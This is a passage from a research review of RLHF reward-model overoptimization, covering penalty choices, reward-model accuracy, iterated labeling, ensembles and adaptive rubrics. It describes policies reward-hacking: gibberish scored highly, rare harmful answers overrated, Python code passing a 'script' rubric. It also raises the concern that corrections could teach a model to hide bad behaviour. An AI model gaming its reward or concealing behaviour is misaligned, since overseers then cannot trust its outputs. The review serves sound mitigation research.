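Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked where on the quality scale errors do the most damage. They assume that the proxy score is a function f of the true score, and that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average true score of the best penalized policy is

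∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β · (e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true score of responses with proxy score u. The factor e^(u/β) gives more weight to responses with higher proxy scores. At β = 0.1, the tenth of responses with the highest proxy scores gets 63% of the weight. Because true scores are evenly spread, the policy's average true score is also its win rate against the reference model. The table applies the formula to three reward models: a perfect one, one that reverses the order of the best half of responses, and one that ranks the best tenth correctly but reverses the order of the rest.

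| KL divergence (nats) | Perfect ranking | Best half reversed | Only best tenth correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 66% | 60% | 45% |
| 0.65 | 81% | 63% | 49% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 60% | 64% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 52% | 97% |

When the reward model reverses the ranking of the best half of responses, the win rate rises and then falls, much as in the measurements with gold models. When it ranks only the best tenth correctly, the policy starts out worse than the reference model but ends up nearly perfect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors about high-quality responses, and that ranking those correctly is enough to guide training. In their calculations, ranking the best 40% correctly keeps the win rate near the optimum.

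The table also suggests why weak optimization suits ordinary reward models. Lightly optimized policies still produce mostly ordinary responses, so they benefit from a reward model that can distinguish mediocre responses from decent ones, and human comparisons contain plenty of both. Excellent responses are scarce in the data because the reference model rarely produces them. Zhang and colleagues therefore used stronger models' responses to build scoring rubrics, which reduced overoptimization in their experiments.

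Under the theory, ranking the best responses correctly also means scoring everything else below them, including strange text that the reference model hardly ever writes. If the best tenth of responses have the correct scores, and all scores are evenly spread, then no bad response can score as highly as the best ones. In Gans's example, the reward model correctly puts the good response above the mediocre one, and it fails only because it puts a bad response above both.

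### Why low test error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on responses similar to its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed that a low enough error on such a test guarantees a good optimized policy if every possible response has some probability of appearing in the data. But the rarer the rarest response is, the lower the error has to be, and with a realistic number of possible responses, no developer could get it low enough.

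However low a test error a developer achieves, the reward model may still greatly overrate a harmful response that is so rare in the data that it barely affects that error. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose reward model has learned to favor refusals when users ask how to build a bomb. The training data contain hardly any harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space, so the reward model could score those highly without anyone noticing. Collecting examples of that style would leave other styles uncovered. If there are enough different ways to be harmful, some of them must always be rare, so no choice of training data is safe.

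They prove that a KL penalty does not remove the problem. For example, suppose all ordinary responses to a prompt have the same proxy score, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.02, as in InstructGPT. A response that the starting model gives once in a million samples then needs to score only 0.28 points higher to make up half the output of the policy that maximizes the penalized score. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.28 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response 57% of the time. A test with 100,000 pairs of responses would have only an 18% chance of including the rare response.

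These worst-case results show that a reward model can pass the test and still lead to a bad policy, but not how often this happens in training. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

### Penalties for rare errors

Rarity makes an error very hard to detect but not very expensive to exploit. Making a one-in-a-million response certain costs 13.8 nats, and a one-in-a-trillion response costs only twice as much. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for penalizing a different quantity, the chi-squared divergence:

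χ² = Σ π(y | x)² / π₀(y | x) − 1

By this measure, the first change costs about a million and the second about a trillion.

They start by defining a proxy as a score that correlates with the true score under a base policy, such as the reference model in RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true score lower than the base policy's. This definition of a proxy allows huge errors on responses that the base policy rarely or never produces, which fits real reward models better than a definition that caps the size of every error.

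A chi-squared penalty fits this definition closely. When the penalty is strong, the best policy changes each response's probability by a percentage proportional to how far its proxy score is from the average. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and true scores, and both gains are measured in standard deviations, the gain in true score is exactly ρ times the gain in proxy score, wherever the errors are. This stops being exact once the penalty is weak enough for the lowest-scoring response's probability to reach zero. If scores extend four standard deviations below the average, that happens after a proxy gain of a quarter of a standard deviation, less than half of what best-of-2 achieves on a bell curve.

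Beyond that point there is still a lower limit for any policy:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ

In Gans's example at β = 0.05, χ² is 0.78 and the formula guarantees an average quality of at least 0.82; the actual average is 0.857. At β = 0.005, χ² is 23 and the formula no longer provides a guarantee. Between these two settings, KL divergence grew fivefold and χ² grew thirtyfold, so χ² was a much stronger warning sign. To use the guarantee, though, a developer has to know the correlation with the true score. If labelers approve of the wrong things, an estimate based on their judgements will be too high.

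How much the new penalty helps depends on the type of error. With a weaker chi-squared penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · max(r(x, y) − t, 0)

where t is a threshold that rises as the penalty weakens. Take the earlier case in which the good answer scores 1, the poor one 0 and a one-in-a-million piece of gibberish 5. With t at 0, the policy gives the good answer more than 99.99% of the time, whereas no KL weight gets it above 79%. In Gans's example, the highest achievable quality rises only from 0.862 to 0.878, because the bad response is fairly common and only slightly overrated. Chi-squared penalties are good protection against rare, extreme errors but do little about common, small ones.

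Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in RLHF and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management. For tasks with many steps, they compared how often policies reach each situation and take each action there, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. Penalizing this difference gave higher true scores than penalizing differences in actions alone in every environment. The chi-squared version often gave higher true scores than the KL version and was less sensitive to the weight of the penalty. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains policies to do well under the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. These policies had consistently better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method.

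Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures called Rényi divergences. The divergence of order a is

ln[Σ π(y | x)^a / π₀(y | x)^(a−1)] / (a − 1)

As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At a = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as a goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response has become more likely. Below the point where the policy writes only top-scoring responses, the best policy for a given limit is proportional to

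π₀(y | x) · max(r(x, y) − t, 0)^(1/(a−1))

At very high orders the exponent approaches zero, so responses above the threshold keep their relative probabilities and the rest get zero probability, which is Taylor's quantilizer. The penalty thus determines how much a very high score counts. Its effect is exponential in the score with KL and proportional to it with chi-squared, while a quantilizer treats it the same as any other score above the threshold.

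Rényi divergence of any order above 1 penalizes exploiting heavy-tailed errors more than KL divergence does. The change that added 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 11.5. The more extreme version, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 18.4. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the proxy gain for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like the one in that example. This limit prevents runaway proxy scores but does not guarantee that the true score will improve.

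They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and judged it with a larger one. To create heavy tails in the small model's scores, they raised them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking but turns a score of 3 into 6,561 at the eighth power. The larger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The results were similar when a policy searched for token sequences that an unmodified reward model scored abnormally high, even if they were nonsense.

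The first set of experiments and the attack both used a penalty weight of 1 throughout. A policy's Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than its KL divergence, so the same weight restrains the policy more under a Rényi penalty than under a KL penalty. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from weaker optimization.

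## What the starting model contributes and what the reward model contributes

Penalties limit the damage a faulty reward model can do, but they don't make responses good. According to claim (c), most of the good behaviour was in the reference model before reinforcement learning began.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on only 1,000 examples, and it became good at following instructions. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Lin and colleagues (2024) got a pretrained model to follow instructions without changing its weights. Their method, URIAL, uses a prompt that explains the task and gives a few examples.

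In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put such results on a common scale by looking for the shortest program that, with access to a pretrained model, reaches a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of added weights. On a test of school mathematics, the pretrained models alone solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, whereas pretraining had used terabytes of data.

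Other results show the limits of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that performance keeps improving as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, which *EvoLM* (2025) compares to the scaling laws of pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not get the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a small open model, above 58.4% on the mathematics test with a program of any length. After full post-training, which included practice problems for that test, the model reached 82.8%. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training had altered weights in the early layers and changed how models use a text when answering a question about it. This affected the quality of their judgements, so the change was not confined to the format of the output.

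Lambert replies to *LIMA* in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Lambert agrees that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour latent in the pretrained model, but denies that this process is superficial. For example, a pretrained model can learn to write out its reasoning through reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems, and it then also scores higher on other reasoning tests. Lambert's team raised the average score of one of its models from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving pretraining mostly unchanged.

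Even if post-training only amplifies latent behaviour, claim (c) does not follow, because something has to determine which behaviour to amplify. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning that is strongly tied to the reference model may only raise the probability of behaviours the model can already produce. In the earlier example with the good answer, the poor one and the gibberish, the policy learned nothing new, but the improvement came entirely from the reward model's scores.

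The reward model could still be the source of the improvement, even though it learned from little information. A ranking of nine responses conveys at most log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings therefore held at most 76 kilobytes of information about what labelers preferred, and less in practice because many rankings covered fewer responses and labelers often disagreed. That is tiny compared with the pretraining data but up to 140 times the length of the program that raised the mathematics score to 72.2%.

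### Where stances and safety behaviour come from

Claim (c) is better supported for a model's stances on contested questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through fine-tuning on demonstrations and then preference training. At each stage the models answered 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each response as supportive, neutral or opposed.

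Fine-tuning on demonstrations changed the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral response on immigration by 38 percentage points in one Llama model, and nearly all of the increase came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made the same model more supportive instead. Both shifts matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat responses were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

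Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed much less. In one set of PPO runs, the probability of a supportive response rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, which is fair for abortion but less so for climate change. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in length, tone and writing style, and seldom in stance.

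To test this, Bhatia and colleagues wrote a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts and always marked the same side as preferred. DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when support was the preferred side. PPO moved it by 2 points at most, whichever side was preferred. They think the KL penalty kept the policy from moving far, and weakening the penalty with a smaller β did allow larger shifts. If they are right, weak optimization can also stop a policy from learning the preferences captured by a reward model.

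In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for much larger models. The team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on demonstrations only, and the resulting models behaved much like the production versions in tests of alignment dilemmas, unsafe responses, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this and does not claim that the result holds for other model families.

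These results suggest that the good behaviour comes from the reference model, but the demonstrations it was trained on may already reflect earlier preference training. WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which had gone through RLHF and tended to give neutral answers. A model that imitates those answers picks up some of the effects of OpenAI's reward model without having one of its own. Developers also use reward models to filter training data. Preference models may therefore have contributed to a model's good behaviour even if it was fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

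### Comparisons with and without preference training

Human judges generally prefer models that have had preference training. They preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports a smaller gain. On one set of helpfulness prompts, raters favoured the RLHF model 44% of the time and the demonstration-only model 30% of the time. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025), raters preferred the model after RLHF by 16 wins to 9 losses, or 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. But Apple used a program to check answers to mathematics and science problems and reward them, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the reward model.

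Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *RewardBench 2*. They used PPO to train one starting model, Tülu 3 8B, against 17 different reward models. The starting model had already learned from demonstrations and averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. DPO on the preference data used for some of the reward models raised the average to 60.3. PPO with any decent reward model did about as well, and the best PPO run did better.

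Some reward models hardly helped at all. When a reward model had started from a different model than the policy had, or had learned from a different set of prompts, the results were much worse, even if it was among the most accurate. The starting model was the same throughout, so the differences must come from the reward models. This contradicts the strong form of claim (c). On the other hand, accuracy made little difference among the well-matched reward models once it was decent, as one would expect if the starting model limits how much there is to gain. (Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so they stopped before any decline.)

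The gains in that experiment were in skills such as mathematics, which is evidence against the old criticism that RLHF only changes style. Lambert's *Lecture 9* reports that the preference stage also improved a broad range of skills in two other open projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. But a model can win over human judges without such gains. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The model wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis and came second. The publicly released version later ranked far down the leaderboard.

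### What a gain under mild pressure implies

The exponential formula for the best penalized policy makes it possible to say what a successful RLHF run implies about its reward model. Suppose that a response's score r is statistically independent of its quality q. After reweighting, the average quality is

E[q · exp(r/β)] / E[exp(r/β)] = E[q]

where E is the average over the reference model's responses. A score unrelated to quality therefore brings no improvement at any β. If light optimization does improve quality, the score must have been informative about responses that the reference model was reasonably likely to write.

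Best-of-n sampling gives an idea of how informative the reward model must be. If its score and response quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.25, best-of-16 gives a better response than a single draw 62% of the time. This rises to 74% with a correlation of 0.5 and 94% with a perfect correlation. If best-of-16 had produced a gain as large as InstructGPT's, the correlation would have to be about 0.5.

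The inference is less secure for a policy trained with reinforcement learning, because changing shared weights can affect quality in ways the formula leaves out. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. Tülu 3 generated 16 responses to each prompt from a range of benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The reward models all chose from the same responses and no training took place, so only their scores could affect the result. Reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench 2 picked better responses, with a correlation of 0.87.

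A gain under weak optimization is no evidence that the reward model scores unusual responses correctly. If it greatly overrates a response that the reference model writes once in a million samples, best-of-16 will almost never return that response, and the results will look the same as if the score had been correct.

A gain also doesn't show why the score is informative. If longer responses from the reference model tend to be better, optimizing against a reward model that only counts words will improve the output for a while. If word count has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, this reward model does as well under best-of-16 as one that evaluates the content but makes enough random errors to have the same correlation.

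### How accurate reward models are

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. In most categories, a reward model must score the correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The "ties" category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring any right answer.

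The table shows results for two models from 2025. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average in the published results. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge.

| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions ("answer without the letter u") | 66.3 | 61.9 |
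| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Accuracy at predicting people's preferences has a lower ceiling than accuracy on RewardBench 2, because people disagree and the correct responses in RewardBench 2 don't depend on a vote among raters. Apple found that graders' preferences differed on 20–30% of its comparisons, mostly for subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. If two graders disagree on a quarter of pairs, even a perfect predictor of the majority view matches an individual grader only 75% to 85% of the time. The figure is 75% if all the disagreement is about pairs that split people evenly, and 85% if every pair splits them in the same proportion.

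Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well than it predicts the results of best-of-n. In the PPO experiment, RewardBench 2 scores could identify poor reward models, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similar policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. These correlations appear to be based on only about six reward models, so they are very uncertain, but they don't suggest a strong relationship.

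### Accurate reward models that train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks responses, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the idealized training described earlier, scores of 1 for the good answer and 0 for the poor one raise the good answer's share from 30% to about 75% in 200 steps. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 rank the answers the same way, but the same improvement takes 20,000 steps.

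Rescaling all the scores may not fix this. A reward model can give widely varying scores to responses the policy rarely writes and nearly equal scores to the likely ones. The important quantity is the variance of the scores among the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, other things being equal. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true score and the proxy score, however accurate the reward model is.

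The main experiment used a large reward model to supply the true score and a small language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. It included five reward models trained on different mixtures of data, and a sixth made by compressing the differences between the true scores without changing their order, so its ranking was perfect. After normalization, the sixth model's rewards had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.63 for a reward model that ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

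The perfect ranking raised the true score significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model did better than training directly on the true score. Across the six reward models, the gain in true score after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. Variance and accuracy combined predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer runs, the true score levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

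The spread of a reward model's scores makes no difference in best-of-n, where only the ranking counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may be why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results so much better. Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model's scores can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, which might explain the poor results that Malik and colleagues got with mismatched reward models. It might even explain why PPO hardly changed the models' stances in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, since a mostly neutral policy produces few opposing responses for the reward model to separate.

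Success in a short training run is weaker evidence of an accurate reward model than it seems. If training stops early, a moderately accurate reward model with widely spread scores can outperform a perfectly accurate one. A disappointing run also doesn't show that the reward model was inaccurate.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model is usually a converted language model and keeps some of what it learned in pretraining, which complicates claim (c)'s contrast between the reference model and the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

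Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. When one developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". The original pretrained models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words.

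Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma but were not enough for a third family, Qwen. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain more than 100,000 pairs, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. One-word answers are also a narrow test of values. Still, some of what a reward model favours comes from its own starting model rather than from the people who compared responses.

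### Success as evidence of learned values

Suppose one reward model has learned what people care about, and another has learned features that are usually present in responses people approve of, such as clear structure, a confident tone and sufficient length. A competent reference model mostly writes responses that both would rank in a similar order, so light optimization against either one brings a similar improvement. The success of RLHF is strong evidence that reward models contain useful information, but it hardly helps us tell which of these two kinds they are.

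The best reward model in RewardBench 2 picked the factually accurate response out of four nearly 85% of the time, which would be hard to do from tone and length alone. But if the preferred and rejected responses in popular datasets rarely differ in stance, a reward model can't learn much from them about which stances people prefer. Claim (c) is therefore wrong about helpfulness and measured skills, where changing the reward model changes the result. It is closer to the truth about the stances and safety behaviour of the models tested so far.

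We can distinguish the two kinds of reward model only by using responses that they rank differently, such as a confident falsehood and a hesitant truth. Such pairs may be rare in the reference model's output, but heavier optimization makes high-scoring falsehoods more common.

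## Ways to optimize further without losing quality

Besides keeping the policy close to its starting point, developers can retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses, build a reward that is harder to exploit, or steer the policy towards responses that the reward model scores accurately. If any of these lets the policy move further from its starting point and keep improving, weak optimization isn't the only thing that can make RLHF work.

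### Fresh labels on the latest responses

The oldest of these methods is to repeat the RLHF loop. People compare responses from the current policy, developers retrain the reward model with the new comparisons, and the policy trains against the new reward model. A single round often falls short because the first reward model learns from the starting model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so it is less reliable about better responses (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). Repeating the loop helps, but it is slow and expensive.

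Two early chat assistants relied on new human comparisons collected throughout training. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies with new comparisons about once a week. Meta also collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. In that formula, a single round gains d(α − β ln d) in true score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β is not the KL weight. Suppose developers split the same distance into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so k rounds together gain

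d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gain. With the invented values used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round gains 1.8 standard deviations at 20 nats, and four rounds over the same distance gain 4.3. At 148 nats, where a single round has lost all of its gain, four rounds still gain 6.8.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which is optimistic because a policy that has already improved usually has less left to gain. It also assumes that distances add up when measured by d. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, since each round would then cover too short a distance for their scaling law to hold. In the invented example, it must fail by the 13th round if true scores follow a bell curve, because it would then predict a gain of more than 6.3 standard deviations at 20 nats, which is impossible. Retraining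 also leaves α unchanged, so it does nothing about errors that are pure noise.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran RLHF for four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty. In the first round, true scores collapsed and became negative beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats. In the fourth round, they stayed positive at those distances if training had restarted from the original model each round.

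Combining the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which may explain part of the benefit. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse. They had no more data than the first reward model, so their improvement must come from training on responses from an already optimized policy. Most versions of the loop gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

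New labels often failed to fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy instead of restarting, its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They think its outputs had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting each round from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. All these policies were trained well past their peaks, so stopping each round earlier might avoid the problem. Gao's formula assumes short rounds that each continue from the last, so the experiment doesn't test it directly.

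### Whether labels can keep up

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave debated how far this approach can go while discussing Gleave's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high when a policy trains against a learned reward model, but low to medium when it imitates demonstrations.

Greenblatt argued that the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes. If the policy finds an exploit, people give the resulting responses low ratings, and the next reward model corrects the fault. On this view, RLHF degrades gradually, and a fragile reward model just means developers need more labels. Greenblatt thought the number needed was acceptable and was falling as models improved.

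Gleave accepted much of this. At worst, the policy would bounce from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But Gleave thought the number of labels needed might grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one, whereas it might grow only linearly if the reward model generalizes well from each correction. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs that fool it, had made networks harder to fool without making them robust. Gleave saw no reason why RLHF would do better.

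In the bell-curve model that Aouad and colleagues applied to preference data, a thousand comparisons support about 7 nats, and 28 nats would take a trillion. Collecting comparisons in two rounds could reduce that trillion to two thousand. Suppose that, after the first thousand, the policy's average response is as good as the best response among them, or 3.7 standard deviations above the original average, with the same spread. The best of another thousand from the updated policy is then about 7.4 standard deviations above the original average, which corresponds to 28 nats. But if the policy only learns to repeat the best responses in the data, the second thousand adds nothing.

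Gleave expected RLHF to need many more labels once models had to learn new abilities. Gleave thought it had so far mostly located skills that the pretrained network already had. Teaching a model to outperform the people whose text it had learned from would take many more training steps, and people might not be able to label fast enough to keep the model from exploiting the reward model. Greenblatt questioned whether superhuman performance would require new abilities. A model that predicts human writing well enough may have to be more capable than the writers, so bringing out its existing abilities could be enough.

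They also disagreed about how much harm a temporary exploit does. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could build it into the model, and that later corrections might train the model to hide it. Greenblatt expected such failures to be mostly harmless and to appear early, when companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix them. As a safeguard, Gleave suggested collecting labels on the newly trained policy, then returning to the previous checkpoint and repeating the training with the corrected reward model. The restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues were similar, but the researchers measured quality and did not look for hidden behaviour.

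Their results give Greenblatt some support, since 1,000 labels per round were enough to prevent the collapse. However, the first reward model was easy to improve on because it had so little data. The gold model also supplied labels instantly, and the policy did not have to learn anything the gold model would struggle to judge. The experiment therefore does not resolve Gleave's main worry.

### Several reward models instead of one

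An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, which ideally make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models each give a good answer 1 point. One of them mistakenly gives a piece of gibberish 5 points, and the other two give it −1. The gibberish then averages 1 point, the same as the good answer. If training uses the lowest score instead of the average, the gibberish gets −1 and is no longer rewarded.

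Coste and colleagues proposed combining ensembles with conservative optimization of this kind in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). The main limitation is that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, as Eisenstein and colleagues report in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2024). Reward models trained on the same data share some of their errors on unfamiliar responses, as Li, Song and colleagues note in *CARE* (2026). If all three reward models have learned to score longer answers higher, taking the lowest score still rewards padding.

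Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. Because each model learned from a different policy's responses, their errors might overlap less. Averaging their scores was no better than using the latest reward model alone when each model had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of combining all the data. The ensembles need more computing power because every reward model has to score every response.

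### Rubrics that separate the best responses

Another way to make a reward harder to exploit is to replace the single overall judgement with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. A second language model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In the theory behind *Chasing the Tail*, errors in scoring the best responses do the most damage, so Zhang and colleagues looked for rubrics that distinguish excellent responses from very good ones.

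GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two responses from other models and added or sharpened criteria to capture the differences between them. In one medical example, two strong answers tied under the first rubric. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two met it.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these rewards and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response.

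| Reward | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of very good responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of very good responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Refinement helped most with pairs of strong responses, the comparisons that the theory singles out. For these pairs, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's own preferences rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors. For weaker responses, it rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. But accuracy on strong responses doesn't fully explain policy quality, because four less varied pairs gave slightly higher accuracy (49.2%) and slightly worse policies.

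In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the first rubric peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the most refined rubrics improved for much longer, but still showed overoptimization late in training.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that disagreements between judges would not be mistaken for overoptimization, but the win rates therefore don't measure what people would prefer. Two professional benchmarks with criteria from human experts offer a partial check. HealthBench scores rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the most refined one, and scores on a finance benchmark rose from 0.269 to 0.302.

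### Rubrics that change during training

Even a good rubric can have loopholes that appear only when a policy exploits them. Li and colleagues describe a prompt for a sports broadcast script, with a rubric that required only that the response be a script. The policy responded with Python code, which counted as a script.

Their method, CARE, revises rubrics while the policy trains. For each prompt, it takes the policy's highest-scoring response, the one most likely to contain an exploit, and compares it with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If a judge model finds that the response met a criterion by a trick, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any later response that violates the prohibition gets a reward of zero. In the script example, it added a requirement that the script be for a broadcast, not a computer program. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important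 real difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion. For a question about music and plant growth, a vague requirement for specific studies became a requirement for at least two named ones.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its responses with GPT-4.1's reference answers. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general rules against exploits delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate kept rising in each of three runs, from 24% at step 100 to about 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300.

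Of the two kinds of revision, closing loopholes alone kept quality fairly stable, but at step 300 the win rate was 23 percentage points lower than with the full method. Sharpening criteria alone brought fast early gains, then a decline after about step 200. The reference answers also mattered. Two frontier models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about exploits when it had a reference answer, and with 65.3% when it did not.

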